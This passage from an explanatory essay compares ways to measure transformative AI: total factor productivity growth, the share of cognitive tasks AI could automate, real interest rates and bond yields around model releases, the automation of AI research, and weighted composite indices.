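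Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and workers earn two-thirds of all income. TFP growth is then 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. Unlike output, TFP doesn't rise just because there are more people or they work longer hours. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) makes the point about hours for productivity in general.

The best-known productivity-based definition of TAI comes from *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025). As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises it, TAI is AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical averages. In the example above, that means TFP growth of 4 to 6.7% a year. Once investment had caught up, output would grow by about 7 to 11% a year, roughly a third of what Cotra requires. Because the threshold is a range,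 two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether AI that raised TFP growth to four times the old rate was transformative.

The definition is neutral about how AI raises productivity, whether through new goods, cheaper cognitive labour or new kinds of economic organisation. But it can exclude a transformation that the growth yardstick would include. Suppose AI systems replace all workers, and firms keep building more of them without improving them. Capital then earns all the income. If capital and output both grow by 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, but productivity growth, measured as the residual, is zero.

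TFP would also probably move no earlier than output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research on a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising their work around a new technology. Statistics miss much of this investment, so measured productivity can be low while firms are preparing for the largest gains.

### The share of tasks AI could do

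Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Davidson also considered using growth, for example the years it takes for GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so it includes a plumber's judgment of what is wrong with a pipe. "Readily", as before, means that firms could profitably make the change within a year. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

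On this measure, takeoff is the time from 20% to 100%. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but he thinks 5% could reflect one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, and AI might already be close to transformative at 50%. Workers receive about half of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, so AI that could readily do 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

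To estimate how long takeoff would last, he asked how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) developers would need to train the 100% system than the 20% one. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. In a simple model where people alone do the research, effective compute grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. His fuller model, in which AI speeds up research and attracts investment, gives five years on his best-guess inputs. When he varied the inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from about ten months to twelve and a half years. A government that waited for the 20% mark to prepare might therefore have very little time.

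The measure assumes that AI matters because it replaces human thinking across the economy. Davidson says his model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, skills that might matter more for who ends up in control.

It is also hard to calculate. Davidson's own rough check in 2023 compared the size of the AI market with the value of automating cognitive tasks. Estimates of the market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of cognitive tasks should add about $500 billion a year to output, so he put the share below 1%. This method infers ability from sales, so it would miss a capable system that nobody had yet adopted.

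The list of tasks changes too. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal write in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of their agenda, that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. That hasn't left four-fifths of today's workforce idle. Fixing the weights at 2020 values stops the list from shifting, but by 2040 an AI could do everything on it while people earned their living from work that didn't exist in 2020.

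The nearest published figure is in Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026. It estimates how much of each occupation the company's AI, Claude, can perform, accounting for how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job. For instance, it estimates that Claude can perform large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. But this is one company's estimate for its own model, and it doesn't test whether there are enough chips to replace the workers.

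### Interest rates

Financial markets can provide evidence of growth that investors expect but that hasn't happened yet. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect TAI, which they define as AI that either pushes world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. Either expectation reduces the supply of loans, which raises interest rates.

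In the simplest model,

real interest rate = impatience + (γ × expected growth in consumption per person) + annual chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 2% a year would raise it to 5%, and so would expected growth of 4%. The rate alone can't distinguish a coming boom from a coming disaster.

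The signal is weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 20% chance that within 30 years they will be dead or so rich that a bond's repayment is worthless to them. A 30-year bond should then lose a fifth of its price, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.75 percentage points. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or saving can easily hide the smaller effect.

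Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. They think share prices are a worse guide. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would push prices down.

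In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either TAI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. According to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010.

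Many estimates of the American natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the timing doesn't fit the explanation that investors are starting to believe in TAI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the rate's movements in the three-day windows around major AI releases and found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it. They call the increase a puzzle, though they warn that the sample is short and their estimates are imprecise.

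Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern in bond yields around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model with a γ of 2, the average fall corresponds to investors lowering their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points.

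AI may also push interest rates down by shifting wealth to rich households that save more, even if the economy grows faster. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that progress in AI makes the US government's finances look safer, so investors accept a lower return for lending to it. The type of release seems to matter as well. Andrews and Farboodi report in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell when companies kept a model's weights private but rose when they published them.

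Economists and policymakers also disagree about whether TAI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought marvellous new goods rather than more of the old ones, people might save to afford them, and rates would fall. Christensen and Rudebusch report that one Federal Reserve governor raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair thinks AI will let the central bank keep rates lower. Bond yields are easy to look up, but settling a bet on whether markets expect TAI would still require someone to interpret them.

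### Automation of AI research

Some forecasters now track AI's role in its own development. One milestone used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, is the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming. The group reasons that such a system would speed up AI research, and that faster research would soon produce systems that could do everything else.

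Benchmarks measure only part of AI's effect on AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But Anthropic argues that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

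Anthropic has begun to publish such evidence. It says Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, though outsiders cannot verify figures like this.

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The Next Web also reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the benefit of speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If programming takes half the time in a research project and AI makes programming ten times as fast, the project runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would run only twice as fast.

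Faster AI research might not transform the economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites recent work by Davidson on how demanding the conditions are for automated AI research to produce explosive growth. A measure of research automation could also miss a transformative AI that human researchers built with little help from earlier AI systems.

### Why forecasters and economists use different measures

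Davidson's work shows how forecasters moved from effects to capabilities. In 2021 he asked whether AI could bring 30% growth, and two years later he measured takeoff by the tasks AI could automate. He granted that growth is "easily measurable", but worried that AI's abilities might "grow explosively but have little, or very delayed, impact on GDP". Kokotajlo had similarly argued for forecasting when the point of no return would come, rather than when growth would accelerate. Capability milestones are also easier to forecast now, because the automated coder looks close enough to predict from existing trends in software work, whereas in 2020 any such milestone would have been a guess about a distant design.

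Economists have mostly measured TAI by aggregates such as productivity, growth and living standards, but some have started from a capability instead. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked participants at their September 2025 conference on TAI to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to work out its effect on the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise defines TAI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and then examines who would receive the income.

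This suits their purpose, because if economists who want to know whether powerful AI would raise growth define it as AI that raises growth, the answer is yes by definition. Chow and colleagues can use either definition because they think AI that can do every cognitive task would plausibly bring rapid growth. Benjamin Jones could not treat the two as interchangeable, because he expects physical experiments and regulation to slow things down.

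### The price of an early warning

In one common scenario, AI automates AI research, then most cognitive tasks, then a large part of actual work, after which productivity and output rise. A measure taken early in this sequence gives more warning, but only if the later steps follow. If three steps remain and each has an 80% chance of following within a few years, a transformation follows an early signal on that schedule only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). World output rises last, so measuring it requires no assumption about later steps but gives no advance warning.

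Interest rates seem to avoid this trade-off, since they could move decades before a transformation and don't depend on how the AI works. But using them replaces an assumption about technology with the assumption that investors will foresee the transformation and trade on it. The fall in yields around AI releases suggests that economists don't yet know how to interpret investors' behavior, even if investors do take AI seriously.

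Using several measures together might help. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose seven groups of indicators: the resources that go into AI, what it can do, output and jobs, financial markets, changes within industries, inequality, and differences between countries. They don't expect any of these to have a sharp threshold at which AI becomes transformative. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses only AI investment, firms' use of AI and the electricity demand of data centres, and treats them as preconditions for a deeper change rather than proof of growth.

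A list like this can't give a date for TAI unless someone combines the measures into a single result. Forecasters who agree on every figure can still disagree about how close TAI is, because they may weight the measures differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that research automation is 70% of the way to its threshold, task automation 40%, interest rates 20%, productivity 5% and output 2%. With equal weights, the world is 27% of the way to TAI. A forecaster who expects automated research to drive everything else might weight the measures 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, in that order, and get 49%. Another who trusts only effects that have already happened might use 5, 10, 10, 35 and 40 and get 12%.

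Fixing the weights in advance would make the index resolvable, but whoever chose them would have to decide how much each step matters before knowing which route AI would take. Some of the measures also overlap, so an index with five indicators of AI investment and one of output would mostly track investment.

A planner can avoid weighting the measures by using each one to trigger a different response. A rise in research automation could trigger outside inspections of AI companies, a rise in the share of automatable tasks could trigger preparations for job losses, and a rise in output could trigger the dividend. Each response would then depend only on the assumptions behind its own measure, but the planner would still have no single date for the arrival of TAI.
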